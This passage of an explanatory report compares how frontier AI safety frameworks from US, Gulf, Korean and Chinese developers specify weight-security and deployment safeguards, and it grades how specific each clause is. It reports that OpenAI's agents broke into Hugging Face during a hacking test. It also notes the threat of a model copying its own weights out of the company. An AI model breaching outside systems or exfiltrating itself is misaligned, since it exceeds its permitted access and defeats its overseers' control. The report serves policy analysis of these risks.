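# How Specifically Chinese, Gulf, Korean and US Frontier Safety Frameworks State Required Safeguards

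## Frontier safety frameworks and which developers have published one

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on what it will do when one of its models becomes capable of severe harm. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These harms include biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, in some frameworks, AI systems that escape human control. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework that September. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

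All twelve policies promise some kind of safeguard on deployed models, but some give outsiders much more detail than others. One company promises only "appropriate" protection, while another lists the controls. The difference matters because most of these policies began as voluntary commitments, and nobody can hold a company to a promise that almost any conduct would satisfy.

### The if-then structure

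A framework is essentially a set of if-then statements. The developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra protection, and tests its models for it. If these tests, called evaluations, show that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. If it cannot, it halts, which means withholding the model from release or, in stricter frameworks, stopping its development.

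There are two kinds of safeguards. Security controls protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft or leakage. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its other safeguards. Deployment mitigations stop users from misusing a model that is in service. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors how people use it, or limits who gets access. A halt condition is a stated circumstance in which the developer must stop deploying or developing the model.

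An evaluation shows only the capabilities that testers managed to draw out of a model, and someone else may draw out more. Models also improve between tests, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach the real threshold before its next full assessment.

The timing of required safeguards also varies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls during development and its other safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

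Test results are often ambiguous, too. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI made the announcement because it could not show that Astra lacked these capabilities, which is a lower bar than showing that Astra had them.

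Anthropic's commitment to pause was originally firm, at least on paper. Its first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In May 2025, Anthropic still described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with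 the weakest protections set the pace.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of the frameworks date from after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is voluntary and closely follows the if-then pattern. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would mitigate it, and to continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, narrowly met that deadline. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) reported the launch on 6 February.

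Under the Seoul text, thresholds should allow an assessment of whether a model has breached them, which favors precision. But companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A developer can therefore say little in public about its security controls, for instance, and still meet the commitment.

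Ten of the sixteen original signatories were on METR's list in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were missing ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The other two of the twelve companies on the list were the chip maker NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic, neither of which signed in May 2024.

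That left Korea and the Gulf with one framework each, from Naver and G42. As well as omitting Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's list has no entry for LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Kakao in Korea, or for Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company. This is fairly good evidence that none of them had a recognised framework at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about the end of 2026, since any of them may have published one by then.

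California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with such rules. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions and duties in separate compliance documents.

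### Four grades of specificity

This report ranks the wording of a dozen policies using the four grades below. The grades are a reading aid for this comparison only, and no developer, regulator or assessor uses them. The examples are invented.

| Grade | What the text contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| General pledge | A promise of "appropriate" or "adequate" safeguards, with no further content | "We will secure our most capable models appropriately." |
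| Outcome statement | What the safeguards must withstand, without saying which safeguards | "Our security will withstand theft by organised criminal groups." |
| Named measure | A particular control or action | "Two authorised employees must approve every access to the weights." |
| Testable requirement | A measure or outcome with a test and a pass mark that an outsider could check | "Before release, an outside team will spend 200 hours trying to copy the weights. If it succeeds, we will not release the model." |

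The scale ranks only precision. A company could write a testable requirement around a very easy test, and a company that offers one line about "adequate" security may protect its model weights well. A named measure is also not always more useful to the public than an outcome statement, since a developer can install the named control and still lose the weights.

A framework can name specific safeguards without committing the developer to them. Google says its additional security measures "may include" background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, so it does not promise any one of them.

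For security, developers often borrow their outcome statements from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND defines five security levels for model weights by the strength of the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. Google recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, and Anthropic refers to RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. Google also uses its own level, "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2.

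The RAND levels in these documents are less concrete than they look. RAND's report pairs the levels with benchmarks, which are lists of concrete measures. Google states in a footnote that it aligns with the levels' goals and principles and sets the benchmarks aside, and it cites the report's warning that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google's recommendation of "Security level 3" is therefore an outcome statement on the scale above, because it specifies roughly what the defence should achieve but leaves the choice of controls open.

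### The documents and their current versions

The table lists the US, Gulf and Korean documents. Cohere, a Canadian company, is on METR's list but falls outside these regions.

| Developer | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI (US) | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; OpenAI is rewriting it |
| Google DeepMind (US parent company) | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
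| Meta (US) | Frontier AI Framework | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
| Microsoft (US) | Frontier Governance Framework | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
| Amazon (US) | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
| xAI (US) | Risk Management Framework | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA (US) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
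| Magic (US) | AGI Readiness Policy | As METR listed it in December 2025 |
| G42 (UAE) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Naver (Korea) | AI Safety Framework (ASF) | First version, 17 June 2024 |
| Naver (Korea) | ASF 2.0 | 7 July 2026 |

The main Chinese texts are the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, and the *AI Safety Commitments* of China's AI Industry Alliance. Only the first comes from an organisation that trains its own large models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework from the commercial developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

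These dates become outdated quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and some of the changes affected the thresholds. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). METR's December 2025 comparison used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, both since replaced. The six US documents whose dates come only from METR's list may also have newer versions.

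OpenAI is hard to grade on its published framework because the company's practice has partly moved beyond it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the following month that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest finished text, but the company has since changed what it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes pausing internal training, holding back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, and introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given use.

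G42 says it built its framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management. Both organisations also assess frameworks, so when they judge G42's, they are judging a document they helped draft.

### A running example

Clauses like these are easier to compare on a single hypothetical case, in which an evaluation finds that a new model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon. The novice has introductory training in biology but no specialist experience. This case is plausible. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that models like its deep research system, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving such help. Anthropic's current policy for a nearly identical threshold is to maintain or improve protections it already runs.

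A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats.

Google DeepMind's matching threshold is "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1". The model reaches it if its help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level applies if the likely harm is significant but not severe.

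G42's threshold fits the example almost word for word: it covers enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

Even among developers that have a threshold, the same finding can mean different things. OpenAI and G42 ask mainly who receives the help. Google also asks how much harm would follow, which model testing alone can't settle because the answer depends on how many people would try and how well other defences would hold. Microsoft sets its levels by the user's skill. Meaningful help with a known weapon for someone with a scientific or technical education is High, and significantly lower barriers for a low-skilled person are Critical, the highest of four levels. A model at the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds could therefore reach Microsoft's highest level if Microsoft classed the novice it helps as low-skilled.

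Naver has no matching capability threshold. Its first framework (Naver, 2024) mentioned "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special use case, and used a matrix to sort AI systems by their purpose and need for safety guardrails. The matrix states no level of model ability that triggers action. The framework's one numerical trigger concerns loss of human control and leads to another evaluation. Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.

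Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifts the company's focus from models to services. Naver now assesses whether a service belongs to a high-impact area under Korea's AI Basic Act, how broad its scope of use is, and how strongly it could affect people's lives, property and fair treatment. The framework no longer mentions biological weapons by name. Naver could class the finding in the example as a risk to life and physical safety, but its response would depend on which service it had built the model into.

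## Security controls required after a threshold is crossed

A developer's other safeguards work only while it keeps the model weights to itself. All but Naver's of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 include some commitment on weight security.

Of the eleven companies, G42 and Google mostly describe the attacker their defences should keep out, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon mostly list controls. Outsiders can check listed controls more easily, but they can't tell whether those controls are sufficient unless the company also says which attacker they should stop.

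### G42's four levels

G42 sorts its defences into four Security Mitigation Levels. They protect against theft of the model's weights, leaks of sensitive data, and model inversion, a technique for reconstructing training data from a model's outputs. The table combines the framework's wording, as METR quotes it, with the sample measures in G42's public summary.

| Level | Models it is for | What the security must achieve | Sample measures |
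|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities | Nothing new on account of catastrophic risk | None; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Capabilities that call for controlled access | Theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored organisation | Access controls, red-teaming, adversarial simulations |
| 3 | Approaching capabilities that could help state programmes | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Encryption, multi-party access controls, zero-trust architecture |
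| 4 | Not described beyond "maximum safeguards" | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights | "Maximum security measures" |

Red-teaming here means asking skilled attackers to try to break in. Multi-party controls stop any employee from opening the weights alone. A zero-trust architecture checks every access request, even one from inside the company's network.

The upper levels are hard to tell apart. Levels 2, 3 and 4 all include state-backed thieves, and level 3 is worded slightly more broadly than level 4 because it also covers algorithmic secrets. An engineer who had secured a model to level 3 could not tell from these descriptions what to add for level 4.

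The sample measures also don't match the outcomes well. Keeping out state-sponsored hackers is very demanding, but access controls and red-teaming are routine at large software companies. Encryption is listed only at level 3. The summary gives only samples, so G42 may well encrypt its weights at level 2 too, but the summary contains no commitment to do so.

G42 maps the levels to its capability thresholds, one for biological threats and one for offensive cybersecurity. The summary lists thresholds and levels separately, so readers have to infer the pairing from the descriptions. The biological threshold is also broad, covering both a model that helps a beginner build a weapon and one that helps design a new, potentially much more damaging weapon, although very different kinds of thieves would want to steal these models.

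G42 planned to phase the framework in, with foundational security protocols in the first six months and red-teaming exercises in the next six. In its launch announcement, G42 (2025) also cited independent audits as a source of accountability. An auditor could confirm that access controls exist, but would have to devise a test for "highly unlikely" because G42 supplies none.

### Google's recommended levels

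Google pairs each critical capability level with a security level and gives its reasons, which few other developers do.

| Critical capability level | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Level 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be sophisticated thieves |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Level 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security unwarranted |
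| Harmful manipulation 1 | Level 2+ | The harm unfolds more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1: the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Level 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, although the speed-up comes from whole systems more than from the weights alone |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1: the model can replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Level 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, but the whole field must adopt this level |

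In its cyber entry, Google accepts that states may want such a model but still recommends a security level designed around insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, because it judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Stating this reason lets outsiders assess the trade-off. G42's level 2 is stricter on paper because it covers state-sponsored thieves, but this doesn't show that G42's weights are safer than Google's.

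In version 3.0, which METR quotes, Google recommended level 2 for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It raised all three to 2+ in version 3.1, the current version.

Google gives examples of measures for each level above 2. At level 2+, they include reviewing training data for signs of tampering, processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and red-teaming that imitates the most persistent hacking groups. At level 3, Google may add controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone. At level 4, it may isolate the weights and strengthen data-centre security. Google promises none of these measures, so any binding commitment is to the outcome.

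Even the outcome has exits. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google will accept the security risk of further development or deployment on any of three grounds:

- Its security reaches the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

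The condition applies to further development as well as release. But it also depends on a comparison with other models, so Google could treat poor protection as adequate if every rival protected a comparable model poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the whole industry.

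OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. It may adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google's framework lets it rely on parity and does not require it to announce that it has done so.

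Google is reluctant to fix a list of controls because, it argues, AI security is an area of active research, and it expects the concrete measures to "evolve substantially". The argument has some force, since a control that stops today's attackers may be useless in two years. Stelling and colleagues argue instead that developers should specify mitigations in advance, because dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly, perhaps before anyone has built adequate safeguards. Google could address both concerns by publishing a binding list and updating it after each review of its framework, which it already commits to conducting at least once a year.

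### The lists at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the longest list of controls that a threshold triggers. For models at High capability, OpenAI "will require" six groups of practices:

- Threat modelling and risk management: staff work out who might attack and how, keep that analysis up to date, and report assessments of the controls to the company's leaders.
- Defence in depth: several barriers overlap, including data-centre security, segmented networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
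- Access management: employees get only the access their jobs require, and log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices.
- Secure development and supply chain: OpenAI reviews code, runs penetration tests and vets suppliers, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- Operational security: on-call staff monitor security logs around the clock, and the company patches known vulnerabilities and runs red-team exercises.
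- Auditing and transparency: third-party auditors regularly validate the controls, and OpenAI publishes summaries of the results.

Most of these are named measures that an auditor could look for individually, but several are vaguely worded. Audits happen "regularly", with no stated interval, and access to a High model "may require additional approvals", which leaves open whether one employee could reach the weights alone.

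The list also may not bind OpenAI. It sits in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, which opens with a warning that the examples are not definitive or comprehensive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) accordingly counts the security controls among the framework's illustrative examples. But the sentence introducing the security list is much firmer, and a specific promise should normally outweigh a general heading. OpenAI could remove the doubt by moving the list into the main text.

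A bigger gap is that OpenAI's list of controls doesn't specify whether they are meant to stop a criminal gang, a state, or both. OpenAI aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service. It aligns its practices with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, neither of which ranks defences by the strength of attacker they withstand.

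OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no list of security controls for Critical capability. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the new text did not yet specify responses to Critical thresholds. These were still missing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

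OpenAI then scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on monitoring and containment at all stages of training as newly urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. According to Constantin, OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although it uses roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI was therefore still working out what the Critical level required after it already had a model that might have reached that level.

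Some of this work concerns the model's own behaviour more than theft by outsiders. The two overlap because a model with enough skill and access could copy its own weights out of the company. In its framework, Google lists protection against this risk among the benefits of good security.

Microsoft combines an attacker with a list, which makes its clause for High-risk models one of the clearest. Security must protect "against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". METR quotes three examples of what that requires:

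- Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core researchers and to safety and security teams.
- It applies several layers of controls in case some fail, and encrypts the weights.
- It runs red-team exercises that imitate the relevant thieves, with outside testers "where appropriate".

Any model that triggers Microsoft's initial assessment of dangerous capability also gets baseline protection before the full result is available. The weak point in the High clause is the word "most", because Microsoft does not specify what share of groups or attempts its defences must defeat. The red team therefore has no threshold for deciding whether the defences pass.

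Microsoft concedes that security practices for Critical risk need further work before they can be effective. It says the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. In principle, a low bandwidth limit would give the security team time to notice a theft. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only outward connection carries one megabit per second, copying them would take about 93 days of continuous transfer. Microsoft has not specified a limit, and "will likely include" is a forecast rather than a commitment.

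### Amazon and descriptions of current practice

Amazon's text has the most technical detail of any in METR's comparison. It describes isolated virtual networks for clusters of training machines, and AES-256 encryption, a widely used standard, for model data and intermediate versions. Engineers must belong to the correct permission group and log in with a hardware token, a small physical device that proves their identity. The service that manages the encryption keys is certified under FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and an outsider could check that certification.

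But Amazon introduces these controls as elements of its "existing security approach". Its commitment for models that reach a Critical Capability Threshold is separate and much less specific. Amazon will implement security measures "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights" or to the model's guardrails. It does not specify an attacker, and the passages that METR quotes do not establish which new controls, if any, Amazon would add to its existing ones.

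One way to tell a duty from a description is to ask what would count as breaking it. If Amazon replaced its hardware tokens with a weaker login system, its description would be out of date, but it would not have broken a threshold commitment, because it never promised tokens as a response to a threshold. Current practices do have an advantage over controls triggered by a threshold, since they protect every model they cover, including one whose dangerous capabilities the company's tests have missed.

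OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also mostly describes what OpenAI does. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and its access controls include multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logs. It runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default, and has outside auditors examine its controls. These measures are more concrete than parts of the Preparedness Framework's list, which qualifies multi-party approval, for example, with "may". None of them depends on a model reaching a threshold, and OpenAI says they are not a complete list.

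California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and to comply with the framework they publish. OpenAI wrote its second document partly to serve as that framework, so it could have to maintain the current security practices it describes there, whatever its models can do. The extent of this obligation is unclear. Stelling and colleagues note that fines run up to $1 million per violation, but that the law does not specify what counts as a violation.

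### Briefer clauses at Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Magic

Meta limits access to a core research team for models at its High risk level and to "a small number of experts" at Critical. Both levels include protections against hacking and theft, but Meta qualifies them only at Critical, with "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta therefore reserves the right to consider cost only for its most dangerous models. This is backwards from a safety point of view, even if the reason is that the strongest protection costs the most.

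xAI makes a claim about the present. It "has implemented" security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That is an outcome statement with a recognisable attacker, but no threshold raises the standard as models improve. xAI does cover a risk that most of the others leave out. It also guards against large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the reasoning that xAI's model produces and so acquires much of its ability without touching the weights.

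When a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA promises to initially restrict access to its weights to "essential personnel" and to have "rigorous security protocols" in place. Magic promises strong access controls and authentication once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the dangerous areas it tracks. It aims to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors", but gives no date or capability level for the latter.

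All these clauses, like those of Microsoft and Amazon, come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the companies may have revised them since.

### Anthropic before and after its 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer than any other developer's framework to a testable security requirement. For a model above the relevant threshold, Anthropic had to meet the "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) by showing that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed these attackers, from hacktivists and organised cybercriminals to corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, which excluded a state that built a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

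Anthropic also said it would demonstrate this by modeling the threats, aligning its controls with standard security frameworks, and documenting how the same criteria applied when a partner hosted the model. It had to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include independent checks of the threat model and tests on a sample of the controls. The red-teamers were to be "industry-renowned" and recognized in competitive challenges. Few frameworks describe their testers in that much detail. But Anthropic did not specify what result would count as failure, such as a red team reaching the weights or a given share of sampled controls not working.

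Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's strongest security target, RAND's level 4, has been only a recommendation to the industry. For the threshold closest to the running example, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. This commitment has some value because the protections Anthropic built for ASL-3 were considerable on paper, but it is only as clear as the public description of them. The old text listed attackers, so a reader could ask whether Anthropic could stop them.

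Anthropic defends its position by arguing that an industry-wide problem needs industry-wide security, and Google makes almost the same argument about level 4. The argument for acting together is stronger for slowing down than for security. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but one that secures its weights alone at least protects its own model from theft. Google answers that this protection has limited social value if a thief can steal an equivalent model from another company. That is true once several companies have reached the same capability, but much less true for the first company to reach it.

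### Naver and the case for leaving weights out

Neither of Naver's frameworks sets any control for model weights. The 2024 text focused on guardrails for deployed systems. Under ASF 2.0, Naver could perhaps classify model theft as harm to economic value from an external cause, but the framework requires no security measure for that category.

Naver's framework centres on services, which gives it some reason to leave out the security of model weights. Naver says its services now combine internal and external models, and that the same model can pose different risks in different services. When Naver builds a service on another company's model, that company normally holds the weights, and Naver can only control how its service uses the model. Weight theft is also mainly a corporate security matter, and Naver may handle it under policies it hasn't published as part of the framework.

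The reasoning fails for the models Naver develops itself. If someone stole one of these models and ran it elsewhere, Naver's impact assessments, user notices and feedback channels would have no effect, because the model would be running outside the services Naver assesses. Naver's governance scheme also covers more than services. Its operations teams apply ASF 2.0 while developing models, and its AI Safety Center manages safety "from the model to the service". The omission would matter little if none of Naver's own models could cause severe harm, but without a capability threshold, the framework sets no point at which Naver would decide that one could.

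### The weights in the running example

In the running example, an evaluation finds that a new model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon.

The finding meets G42's biological threshold. Level 2 looks like the best fit, because level 3 is for capabilities that could help state programmes, and the finding concerns a beginner with introductory biology. G42 would have to make theft highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group, and pause if its security fell short. Someone at the company could still argue that level 3 applies because a model that helps build biological weapons has done more than "approach" hazardous capability.

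What Google must do depends on how much harm it expects. If a model has reached CBRN uplift level 1, Google must provide level 2+ security or rely on one of the other two grounds for accepting the risk. At the lower tracked level, no recommended security level applies, and Google need only decide that existing protection is adequate or that open release is worth the risk.

OpenAI would treat the model as High and require all six groups of practices during development, even before it has decided to release the model. Naver would have no specific obligations to secure the weights. It would assess the services that use the model, and if another company had built the model, that company would usually hold the weights.

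After a threshold is crossed, OpenAI's security controls would be the easiest to audit, because an auditor could check for multi-factor authentication and ask for the latest third-party audit. At Google, the auditor would first have to find out which ground the company had relied on. At G42, the auditor could confirm that access controls and red-teaming existed, but would have to judge whether state-sponsored theft was highly unlikely. Naver's framework has no security clause to audit.

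### Grades for the security clauses

The table below grades each document by the most specific security control it requires once a model crosses its threshold, and notes where a document only describes current practice. No document reaches the top grade, which is for a testable requirement. Outsiders can check the certificate for Amazon's encryption keys and the audits at OpenAI, but neither developer specifies a result that would stop it from proceeding.

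| Document | What triggers the duty | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Capability threshold | Outcome statement, with sample measures | Levels 3 and 4 describe almost the same attacker |
| Google, version 3.1 | Critical capability level | Outcome statement | Google may accept security it "otherwise" judges adequate |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High capability | Named measure | No stated attacker; no list for Critical |
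| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None | Named measure, as current practice | Not tied to a threshold |
| Microsoft | High or Critical risk | Named measure, with an outcome statement | Critical measures are only "likely" |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Outcome statement; named measures as current practice | No stated attacker |
| Meta | High or Critical risk | Named measure | Commercial qualifier at Critical |
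| xAI | None | Outcome statement, as current practice | The standard does not rise with capability |
| NVIDIA | Frontier capabilities before deployment | Named measure | Restricts access only "initially" |
| Magic | Evidence of proficiency in a tracked danger | Named measure, with an outcome statement | No date for withstanding states |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability threshold | Named measure, with an outcome statement | No result that counts as failure |
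| Anthropic, 2026 versions | Capability threshold | Outcome statement, as an industry recommendation | Own plan is to maintain or improve existing protections |
| Naver, 2024 framework | None | No provision | Covers deployed systems only |
| Naver, ASF 2.0 | None | No provision | Covers services, including those built on Naver's own models |

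## Safeguards required before a dangerous model is deployed

Good security keeps a model's weights inside the company, but some customers who use the model through the company's products may want help with a weapon. Deployment mitigations have to prevent the model from giving that help. People usually get around these safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Developers therefore rarely rely on refusal training alone.

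A fixed list of deployment safeguards is harder to write than a fixed list of security measures. Encryption protects weights whatever the product, but a filter that suits a public chatbot may be useless in a tool for laboratory scientists who ask about pathogens every day. Most developers wait to choose safeguards until they have a dangerous model and a planned product, but settle some other part of the decision in advance. G42 describes the attacker, Naver sorts its services, Google sets out a review, OpenAI requires a measurement, and xAI sets a pass mark.

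### G42's Deployment Mitigation Levels

G42's levels apply to products it releases to outside users, on the assumption that nobody has broken into its development environment. The table combines the framework's wording, as METR quotes it, with the sample measures in G42's public summary.

| Level | Models it is for | What the safeguards must achieve | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities | Nothing new on account of catastrophic risk | "Basic safeguards" |
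| 2 | Capabilities that need focused monitoring | Even a determined user cannot reliably get advice on CBRN weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of anomalous behaviour |
| 3 | Approaching significant capability thresholds | Resists sophisticated attempts to jailbreak or misuse the model | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing |
| 4 | High-stakes models with critical functions | Resists concerted attempts backed by state programmes | "Maximum safety protocols" |

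Level 2 is the most informative because it specifies what the user must not get. But it covers a very wide range of harms, including weapons advice, cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit images. A filter that misses one request in a hundred may be good enough for fraudulent emails but not for weapons advice. G42 applies the word "reliably" to all these harms without defining it.

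Each level assumes a stronger attacker, who is determined at level 2, sophisticated at level 3, and backed by a state at level 4. This is clearer than G42's security scale, where state-backed thieves appear at three of the four levels. But the gap between levels 2 and 3 is probably smaller in practice, because a determined but unskilled user can copy a jailbreak that a skilled one has posted online.

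The sample measures fit the levels less well. Those for level 2 are controls, while those for level 3 are mostly ways to test whether controls work. G42 would need adversarial testing at level 2 as well, because it can't otherwise know that a determined user would fail to get around the controls. Level 4 has no sample measure, although keeping out a state programme is the hardest task on the list.

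In its launch announcement, G42 promised that when a model approaches a threshold, it would add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment. G42 chooses which of these to do, though its outside reviewers could at least ask which level it had assigned to each model and what testing supported that decision.

### Naver's two matrices

Naver's policy has no provision on weight security, but both versions have a rule for choosing deployment safeguards. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) sorts AI systems by their purpose and by how much they need guardrails:

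| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: withhold until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
| Special purpose | Risk identified: open only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy |

Each cell contains an instruction that a product manager could follow. The most concrete is to limit access to special-purpose systems, which is sensible because a tool for chemists is much less dangerous if only known chemists can log in. However, Naver doesn't specify how it would authorise users, so authorisation might mean anything from signing a contract to ticking a box.

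Naver adds that guardrails on general-purpose systems should prevent users from accessing special-use capabilities. A general chatbot should therefore not help with biochemical weapons even if the underlying model could.

Naver's teams establish a system's need for guardrails by working together to identify risks and calculate their probability over the system's whole life. The framework doesn't state the probability at which the need changes from low to high. Two teams could therefore look at the same evaluation and place the system in different columns of the framework's table, and that choice decides whether a general-purpose system goes on sale.

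The 2024 text also does not describe guardrails against weapons in any detail. It cites safety updates to HyperCLOVA X, Naver's family of language models, and datasets on Korean culture and society. Naver also held a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024 across seven categories, including cyberattacks, disinformation and illegal content, but none was specifically about weapons. Naver requires the safeguards to have "proven effective" before deployment but sets no test for effectiveness.

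ASF 2.0 instead starts by classifying the service. A service belongs to the special domain if it falls in an area of high-impact AI under Korea's AI Basic Act, and to the general domain otherwise. The framework then divides general-domain services by how broad their use is.

| Service | Naver's rating | What Naver requires |
|---|---|---|
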